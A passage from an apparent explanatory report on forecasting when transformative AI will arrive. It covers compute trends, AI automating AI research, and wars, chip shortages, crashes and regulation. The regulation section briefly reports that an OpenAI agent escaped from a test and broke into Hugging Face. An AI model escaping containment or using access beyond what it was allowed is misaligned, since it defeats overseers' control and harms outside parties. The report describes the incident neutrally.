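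A new method might also need more compute than the old one, or take a century to find. Earlier forecasters underestimated the compute needed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 from the computing power of the brain. His forecast of computing power was almost exactly right, but like Kurzweil he left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that this amount lies somewhere between what evolution's blind search used and what a child's efficient learning uses, and that new methods should bring it closer to the child's.

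The 2022 review collects replies to his Go example from other researchers, who gave a different account of how new methods arise. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than research labour, and that people tend to develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm works well over a certain range of compute and then stops improving. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well on small computers, and new ones matter mainly because they can make use of larger computers.

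Chess offers some evidence for this. According to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Cotra, modern software would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winning program used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than 1,000 times. He added that nobody could have reached the standard of 2015 by running the 1995 software on faster machines. Better software may only modestly reduce the compute needed to reach an old target, yet be indispensable for reaching a new one.

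Yudkowsky and his critics therefore agree that old methods eventually stop scaling. They disagree about whether new methods arrive well before the compute does or at about the same time. If Shulman is right, new methods are part of the smooth trend that Cotra extrapolated and bring TAI forward very little.

The record up to early 2026 fits Shulman better. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared, and the relation between compute and performance had mostly held. Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, while better algorithms contributed a factor of 3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for a little over half of the progress, and improvements within deep learning accounted for the rest.

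The retrospective still gives Yudkowsky credit for the either-or form of his argument. TAI now looks likely well before 2050 because deep learning improved much faster than Cotra assumed. But an early arrival for that reason would reflect an error in her inputs and would not make other routes more likely. Karnofsky doubted that the paradigm would change soon, noting that neural networks had been a leading approach for most of the field's history and that the frequent changes of method before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress. None of those changes produced TAI, so the chance that a new paradigm will produce it is smaller than the chance that a new paradigm will appear.

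### AI that automates AI research

AI could also speed up the research that makes AI better. The large training run would still be needed, but somebody could afford it sooner because better algorithms would reduce the compute it requires. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added this feedback loop to a compute-based model in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023).

In Tom Davidson's model, AI takes over a rising share of the economy's tasks, including research on chips and software, as effective compute grows. His central estimate is that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra's trends imply, this would take about ten years. If AI assistance made algorithms improve three times as fast, it would take a little over six years,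 and if ten times as fast, less than three.

According to the 2026 retrospective, Davidson's calculations moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's original curve gives about 31% for 2043, so if Davidson is right, leaving out the feedback made her probability for that year about 19 percentage points too low. Automated research accounts for only part of the shift, because he also assumed that companies would invest faster once AI had proved its value.

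#### How much research AI has automated

Developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported a figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect both results, think Anthropic's figure is very likely an overestimate. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

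Other measures come from AI companies' own work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

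These measures mostly concern carrying out research and choosing between options. On inventing new methods, Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that point in different directions. In a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) drew on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in execution and in taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Four attempts are too few to show how often AI fails. The two results are compatible, because an idea can impress a reader and still fail when a model tries to carry it out.

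#### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be to accelerate AI progress with no growth in researchers or chips. A gain in capability raises research effort, extra effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise capability again. Progress accelerates by itself if each trip round this loop returns more than it started with:

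(gain in algorithms per unit of research effort) × (gain in effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first term is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The third term is the 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the second must exceed 1/6.5 to pass the threshold. This means each extra point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if the new version made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

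The available evidence suggests that it did not. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that time, as Anthropic's researchers estimated, each point raised it by about 9%. METR's survey figures imply only 2% to 4% per point.

Even the 9% is probably too high, because people are only one input to research. Researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training leading models, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate. Under the economists' assumption that an input's share of the cost measures its contribution, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% a point. An error in the other direction is also possible, because the threshold falls to about 7% if algorithms across all stages of training improve tenfold a year instead of threefold.

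A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, each gain produces a further gain three-fifths as large, so an initial gain of 1 eventually grows to 2.5 (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...). At 3% a point, it grows to 1.25. Over Davidson's last four orders of magnitude, the larger multiplier would save about three years and the smaller one less than a year. Only the larger saving would offset the two-year delay that graders and training environments probably cause.

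Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and their model allows for a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median estimate of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records.

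#### What could slow the loop

Research needs ideas and experiments, and experiments need chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If ideas and experiments cannot replace each other, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for chips. Nobody knows how far one can replace the other. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite examined how laboratories responded to changing prices, but its results were unclear.

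Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they show their value. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times a year at small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, algorithmic research achieves nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. Automated research could then bring forward the date in a compute-based forecast only as far as the supply of chips allowed. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because their employers kept building larger computers. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with a fixed amount of compute.

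AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them nearly free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

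### Seven ways to reach TAI by 2035

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report published with the research group Convergence Analysis, combines several of these routes into seven scenarios in which TAI arrives by 2035. Five depend on larger training runs, *recursive improvement* (AI progress speeding up further AI progress), or both.

| Scenario | Scaling of compute | What leads to TAI | Place in a compute-only forecast |
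|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Continues | Larger training runs alone | Already included |
| Rising Tide | Stalls | Income from AI pays for more compute | Earlier affordability date |
| New Spark | Stalls | Automated research keeps progress at its current speed | Cancels a delay |
| New Engine | Stalls | Automated research speeds progress up | Earlier affordability date |
| Dual Engine | Continues | Larger runs and automated research together | Earlier affordability date |
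| Two further scenarios | Not the main cause | A new approach to AI | Other route |

*Pathways* treats the number of plausible scenarios as a reason to put more weight on short timelines, without favouring any one scenario. How much more weight depends on whether one scenario can fail without the others failing too.

A lasting chip shortage would weaken all five scenarios that rely on scaling or recursive improvement, along with the Straight Path that a compute-only forecast already covers. Rising Tide and Dual Engine need many more chips, and in New Spark and New Engine the automated researchers need chips for their experiments. The two scenarios that depend on a new approach could still happen during a shortage, but only if the approach used much less compute, as a method that learned the way a child does would.

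## Wars, catastrophes and economic downturns

A war, a pandemic or a financial crash could cause a chip shortage that weakened most routes to TAI at once. Such events can reduce compute by destroying chip factories, making electricity expensive or frightening off investors. A forecaster can represent this in a compute-based forecast by entering higher chip prices or lower spending. Such events can also stop people from developing or using AI. A war might kill or conscript researchers, and a country whose economy has collapsed could not grow ten times faster by adopting AI. Cotra's model has no input for either effect, so a forecaster has to allow for them separately.

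In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's examples, war could make compute scarcer by wrecking data centres, power plants and the few sites that make certain chip-making tools. But AI experts are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and losing thousands of them would plausibly set progress back by years without showing up in the price of chips.

### The odds of war, pandemic and depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most explicit attempt to quantify the risk from these events. For each one, they estimate the chance that it does not delay transformative AGI, their more demanding target, past 2043 or 2100.

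| Event | No derailment by 2043 | No derailment by 2100 | Reasoning for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 90% | 40% chance of a severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% | 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% by an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | 98% | 10% chance of a depression, 50% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline |
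| All three | 60% | 84% | Product of the rows above |

Most of the war risk comes from a possible conflict over Taiwan. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lean towards about 30% for a Taiwan war and 10% for a world war, then raise the total because progress towards AGI would make war more likely. A government that expected a rival's AGI to wipe out its exports and military power might attack before the rival finished building it.

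For pandemics, they start from a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak as deadly as the 1918 influenza, which gives an 18% chance by 2043. They expect only about a quarter of such outbreaks to delay AGI past 2043. COVID-19, which they call mild, supports this low estimate. It disrupted chip supply chains for years, yet the largest training runs grew rapidly over a period that included the pandemic.

The depression estimate counts only one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of US history, the Great Depression. US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, although inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s.

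These percentages measure the chance of missing a deadline, so they depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably be in the last five years, when a delay of a few years can be enough to miss the date. They advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to lower the percentages substantially.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

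War, pandemic and depression reduce the final probability much less than the technical steps do. Without them, the joint probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would be about 0.7% instead of 0.4%. A reader can therefore accept the estimates for these three events and still reject the 0.4%.

One objection to the total is that multiplying many uncertain steps nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance have a joint probability of 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede the point and say the method would be unfair if it ignored parallel paths to the same result or did not make each probability conditional on the earlier steps.

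They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and that their one strong assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips. When they conditioned the later steps on the earlier ones, they allowed for a higher chance of war and engineered pandemics in a world close to AGI, but a lower chance of natural pandemics. They also cite their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method does not force a tiny probability.

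This reply doesn't fully deal with steps that can make up for one another. By their own estimates, the chance of building enough chips and power plants is 98% if AGI needs fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers and below 1% if it needs a billion. So if this step succeeds, AGI probably needs few chips, and a war over Taiwan would delay it less. Their 75% chance that a severe war causes a long enough delay is probably too high in those cases. They acknowledge in a footnote that a different ordering of the steps might be better, though they think this affects the 2100 estimates more than those for 2043.

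### How slower compute growth delays capabilities

When a shock reduces compute, forecasters need to know how much a given loss of compute slows AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this for METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own. New ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better, so keeping up a steady rate of improvement takes ever more experiments. In the long run:

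growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, then:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The term ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Because time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

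To check this, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but were trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for models that had too little data for their size. The estimated ε is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens slightly for the largest models.

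The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |
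| Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth. The row with diminishing returns uses a slightly bent curve, which fits the data a little better than a straight line. That small change more than triples the delay, so these figures illustrate how sensitive the dates are to the choice of curve and are not firm predictions.

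Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case in which both researchers and experiments contribute to algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Their model excludes AI that speeds up its own improvement without more chips, and they say the forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins. The assumed slowdown starts around 2028, so data from 2026 cannot test it.

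Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to compute. Suppose a shock keeps affordable compute flat for five years. On her central trends, algorithms keep improving, so the affordability date moves back by only about three and a half years. If algorithmic progress needs growing compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the date moves back by the full five. A compute-based forecast that includes a shock can therefore still understate the delay.

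### Taiwan's chip factories

A war over Taiwan is the largest single threat to the supply of compute. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. An invasion could stop production even if the factories survived. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the factories would not be operable after an invasion because they depend on a constant supply of foreign materials, spare parts and software.

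*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on a forum for AI forecasters, argues that forecasts usually assume a war over Taiwan would be about AI. China might attack for other reasons before either side takes advanced AI seriously. The post reports that traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thinks the 2027 number is a bit high and has bet against it, but argues that forecasters who leave war out should say so and estimate how likely it is.

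No such war had begun by September 2026, more than three years after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. This is weak evidence about these odds, because at the superforecasters' rate of about 3% a year, a war in that period was unlikely anyway.

If a war stopped chip production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, but they would soon be a small share of what the world would otherwise have had. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. After 20 months without production, the world would have only about a fifth of the compute it had been on course to have.

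The Taiwan post cites two estimates of how long the disruption would last. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that global microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, since CNAS reports that building a new chip factory takes two to four years and sometimes longer. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona and plans five more factories there, which would reduce the disruption if they open before a war starts. But customers had booked all the output of its planned fourth Arizona factory before construction began.

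War would also do damage unrelated to chips. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, who heads the de facto US embassy in Taipei, said a conflict could do more economic damage than the Second World War. Greene has a diplomatic reason to stress the cost of an attack, but even a much smaller loss would slow the adoption of AI.

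War could also bring some spending forward, since a wartime government might reach Cotra's ceiling on training budgets years before a company would. The Taiwan post raises the possibility of both secret state AI programmes and attacks on chip factories and data centres. The loss of chips would probably outweigh the extra spending, because money would buy little if the factories had stopped.

### The Iran war and energy prices

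A war in 2026 gives some idea of how well the chip industry withstands a smaller shock. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. The closure disrupted about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined whether a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would slow the building of AI data centres. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, but power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten TSMC's chip production, because its electricity cost only about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, but chipmakers could probably outbid other users.

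Epoch AI expected more harm to new data centres in Europe and Asia, where a 10% to 20% increase in total costs might stop some projects. American data centres had little exposure, because the United States produces more gas than it uses and could not export more. Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect might be the loss of tens of billions of dollars a year in investment from the Gulf states, though the industry's capital spending might soon pass $1 trillion a year.

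Later evidence fits this analysis. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* projected that global growth would slow to 3.1% in 2026 if the conflict stayed limited. By July, the IMF thought AI investment was cushioning the world economy against the war (Asoodani, 2026, *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much AI computing power in the third quarter as in the second.

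Most wars may barely affect a compute-based forecast. Epoch AI warned that its conclusion would not hold if the war escalated dramatically, and the war never reached the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that the industry depends on.

### Shortages of memory and chips

Chip supply can also fall short without a war. Cotra's estimate of affordable compute assumes that anyone with the money can buy chips, but in 2026 buyers often couldn't. CNAS reports that in late 2025 demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what the company could produce, and that manufacturers sell much of their capacity under long contracts, so extra output may be unavailable at any price.

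Memory is also scarce. Data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, this year, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Micron, one of the three companies that dominate the market, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028. The head of Taiwan's Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to meet demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). These executives sell memory and benefit when customers expect shortages, but sharp rises in DRAM prices support their forecasts.

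The shortage has already interrupted one of the trends that compute forecasts extrapolate. According to CNAS, renting an H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Newer chips still deliver more computation per dollar. If the price of a FLOP did stay flat for three years, Cotra's affordability date would be only about 11 months later, because spending would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving on her trends.

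Shortages also affect the industry as a whole more than they affect its largest training run, since a rich developer can outbid others for chips. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 but still faster than the 1.9-fold yearly growth in affordable compute that Cotra assumed. A slowdown of this size is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts that extrapolate the steep growth of the early 2020s than for Cotra's. Epoch AI thinks scaling can continue only if the construction of new computing capacity speeds up. With AI capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year, that would take dramatic economic changes.

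### An investment crash

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding derailment by a depression at 95%. This probably understates the financial risk, because a crash confined to AI could be enough to slow compute growth, and crashes in a single industry are much more common than depressions.

The internet is the obvious comparison. Internet companies' worldwide revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to about $800 billion in 2000, doubling roughly every year. After the dot-com crash, growth slowed about tenfold. Annual revenue is still below $10 trillion, so it has doubled fewer than four times in about 25 years, even without adjusting for inflation. The internet kept spreading, but the revenue trend of the 1990s was a very poor guide to the next 25 years.

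If spending on the largest training run followed the same pattern from 2025, it would double about every seven years instead of every two. With Cotra's other central trends unchanged, the medium-horizon run would then become affordable in the early 2050s instead of the mid-2040s. A temporary crash would cause a shorter delay. Five years without growth in spending would move the date back by about two years if algorithmic progress stayed on schedule, and by nearly three if it slowed along with compute.

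AI companies have become more exposed to a loss of investor confidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise money from investors. eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says* reports the IMF's warning that investors might lower their expectations of AI's productivity, and that a broader market correction could take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth. That mild global slowdown would be much worse for an industry that depends on rapidly rising investment.

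Demand for AI was growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS. This growth makes a sudden loss of customers less likely than it was for many internet companies in 2000.

In 2025, Epoch AI expected scaling to slow even without a crash. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors who are unsure of their returns prefer to spend in stages, checking each product's earnings before paying for the next.

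A crash would affect chip supply for years afterwards. Chipmakers expanded after the pandemic shortages, found that customers had ordered twice to be safe, and made large losses. CNAS reports that TSMC and the main memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which helped cause the 2026 shortage. But a crash also leaves unused factories and cheap chips. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk that the present shortage will end in this kind of overcapacity. A developer that still had money could then train a large model more cheaply, so compute would fall less than spending.

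A burst AI bubble might also drive researchers out of the field, which a compute model would miss. A reader commenting on Todd's newsletter argues that such a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in both investment and the number of people joining the field.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The effect of rare events on a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and how well AI work recovers afterwards. The table below assumes a 1% chance each year, from 2025, of an event that stops all AI work for ten years. It uses Cotra's affordability curve as the arrival curve in a world without such events and compares three kinds of recovery.

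| | 2030 (5 years) | 2040 (15 years) | 2100 (75 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one interruption | 5% | 14% | 53% |
| Forecast without interruptions | 8% | 24% | 78% |
| Points lost if AI then catches up with its old schedule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Points lost if AI resumes where it stopped | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Points lost if AI never resumes | 0.1 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

Over five years, it makes no difference whether AI progress catches up after a ten-year interruption or merely resumes, because an interruption that began in that period would not have ended. By 2100 this matters more than anything else. If progress catches up completely, only interruptions in the 2090s still have an effect. If it merely resumes, each interruption delays everything after it, and the loss grows as the century goes on. The constant risk of new delays stays important even though any single early delay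 matters less with time.

AI development could plausibly catch up completely after a short financial crash, when the factories and researchers remain and only money is missing. This is much less likely after a war that destroys factories, since the world would have to rebuild them before growth could resume. In peacetime, research on algorithms could continue during a chip shortage and allow some catching up, but less if the experiments also need growing amounts of compute.

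A 1% yearly risk is lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, since their 60% chance of avoiding all three events by 2043 corresponds to about 2.6% a year. At that rate, if each event halts AI progress for ten years and it then resumes where it stopped, a compute-only forecast is about 4 percentage points too high for 2040 and 8.5 points too high for 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more optimistic about 2100 because they expect AI to recover from most delays by then. That is true of any single delay, but at 2.6% a year more than one would probably occur by 2100.

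Permanent damage would raise the 2100 loss further. If one in ten of these events ended AI development for the rest of the century, the total loss would be about 12 points, slightly more than other routes to TAI added in the earlier worked example. Nobody has good evidence for the one-in-ten figure. No modern war, pandemic or depression has permanently ended work on a major technology, but none has destroyed an industry as concentrated as advanced chipmaking.

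## Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

Unlike wars and pandemics, regulation of AI is mostly a response to AI itself. Governments are most likely to restrict AI when powerful systems look close, which is also when the probability in a compute-based forecast is rising. They can also restrict compute, the input that the forecast counts. Compute is easier to control than algorithms, which researchers can carry in their heads, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and run in large data centers that use a lot of power.

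A war with the same chance of starting every year is more likely to disrupt a transformative model due in 2060 than one due in 2030, because it has more years in which to start. A law prompted by alarming AI systems could come at the same stage of development in either case, so the risk of such a law need not grow with the time until the model is due.

The table shows how many points a delay of each length would take off Cotra's published curve if it were certain to happen, calculated as for the five-year delay earlier. A delay with a one-in-four chance would take off a quarter as many.

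| Delay from regulation | Loss in 2036 | Loss in 2050 | Loss in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 years | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 years | 11 | 23 | 6 |
| 20 years | 15 | 39 | 12 |
| Lasting ban | 15 | 47 | 78 |

### The comparison with nuclear power and cloning

In a 2022 comment on Cotra's *Two-year update*, a reader argued that regulation could be one of the biggest factors her forecast left out. To transform the economy, AI would have to take over much of management and make many decisions without human approval. The commenter doubted that politicians, voters and ethics committees would allow this. Governments have tightly limited nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic engineering of people, and many engineers refuse to work on such technologies without restrictions. However, cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers spread under relatively few rules.

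The commenter also thought that governments could slow AI if they wanted to. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and would be hard to hide from international inspectors. In 2020, governments put more than half the world's population under some form of stay-at-home order, which had less precedent than limiting the manufacture of one technology. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that assumed no coordinated slowdown would look bad in hindsight. Cotra stated that assumption openly, so her forecast would not be wrong in that case, but it would have been of little use for planning.

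One objection to expecting an international slowdown is that a country that developed advanced AI while others held back could become enormously rich, so every party to an agreement would have a reason to break it. Governments have failed to close tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. One reply is that people once made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell thought that only a world government could stop nations from building and using them, yet most countries have never built any. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons don't make their owners rich, as advanced AI could.

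Other readers replied that the warning signs would be too weak to make people demand strict rules in time, because people tend to dismiss each new ability as soon as a machine has it. Events in 2026 contradict part of this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

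In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace of development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Saxena (2026) reported that month in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills in the main bipartisan package had reached the House floor. The sceptics seem to have been wrong that people would ignore the warnings, but so far right that warnings would not quickly produce binding federal law.

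They also expected AI to become a party-political issue, which would make lasting rules harder to pass. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Despite the partisan gap, a majority in each party favored more regulation.

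### How much compute controls would slow AI

A tax on chips would delay the affordability date by less than its size suggests. A worldwide 100% tax would halve the compute a dollar buys, which would delay the date by about nine months on Cotra's central trends. At the faster pace Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the delay would be less than four months.

The comments under *Updating my AI timelines*, a December 2022 post apparently by the same writer who raised the 20-year delay, include a similar estimate that a tax of this size would cause a delay of "only months". By then the writer had lowered the expected delay from regulation to between 3 and 10 years, but still saw a greater than 10% chance of controls that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. A 99% cut would set them back five years on Cotra's trends and about two years at the recent pace.

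A one-off cut shifts the affordability curve later but leaves it just as steep. To delay AI for longer, a government would have to limit how fast compute grows or cap it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which people worried about AI risk agreed at least that a successful pause would ban the most advanced models, such as any that used more training compute than GPT-4. Developers could still have improved their algorithms under such a ban. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer that had kept to GPT-4's training compute since 2023 would have 27 times as much effective compute today.

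How long a cap would hold depends on how much algorithms improve. Suppose governments permanently limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP. Cotra assumed algorithms could cut the compute requirement by a factor of 100,000 at most. Even then, the median requirement for every anchor except the lifetime one would stay above the cap, so the cap would permanently block most of the compute route to transformative AI. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year without limit, the medium-horizon requirement would fall to 10^26 FLOP by about 2038, several years before Cotra expected anyone to be able to afford a medium-horizon run without a cap.

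The truth is probably between these extremes. Algorithmic research needs compute for experiments, so a limit on all large-scale computing would slow both algorithmic progress and growth in training compute, whereas a limit on training runs alone would leave researchers free to experiment. A cap would also give developers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute. It would therefore lower the probability of TAI through compute growth more than the probability of TAI overall.

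Existing American compute controls restrict exports of advanced chips to China but don't limit what American developers can train. They can also be hard to enforce. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The scandal has increased support in Congress for stricter export controls.

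### Rules on training and rules on use

Rules can stop a company from training a powerful model or stop people from using it. The difference matters because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. If the law required a licensed person to treat patients, sign off accounts or drive a lorry, a model capable of transforming the economy could go unused for years while the economy grew at its usual rate.

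Rules on how AI may be used limit growth in the same way as gaps in its abilities. If the law reserved a fifth of the work for people, AI could make the work as a whole at most five times faster, however capable it was. Even a few protected occupations could keep growth below Cotra's tenfold threshold if the rest of the economy depended on them.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Regulation accounts for much of the probability of a gap longer than three years and almost all of the probability of one longer than ten. According to the post, regulation has delayed even Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, by only about five years. A delay that long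 across the whole economy would take 11 percentage points off Cotra's probability for 2050, as in the earlier worked example.

That delay estimate is probably too long for the economy as a whole. Many jobs need no government approval, and success in those jobs would give regulators evidence that AI is safe elsewhere. AI companies can also use their own models to speed up research before selling them. A commenter under *Updating my AI timelines* expected regulation to substantially delay the broad use of AI, but not the date at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Rules on use therefore matter less for forecasting that danger than for forecasting economic growth.

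### Laws and bills in December 2026

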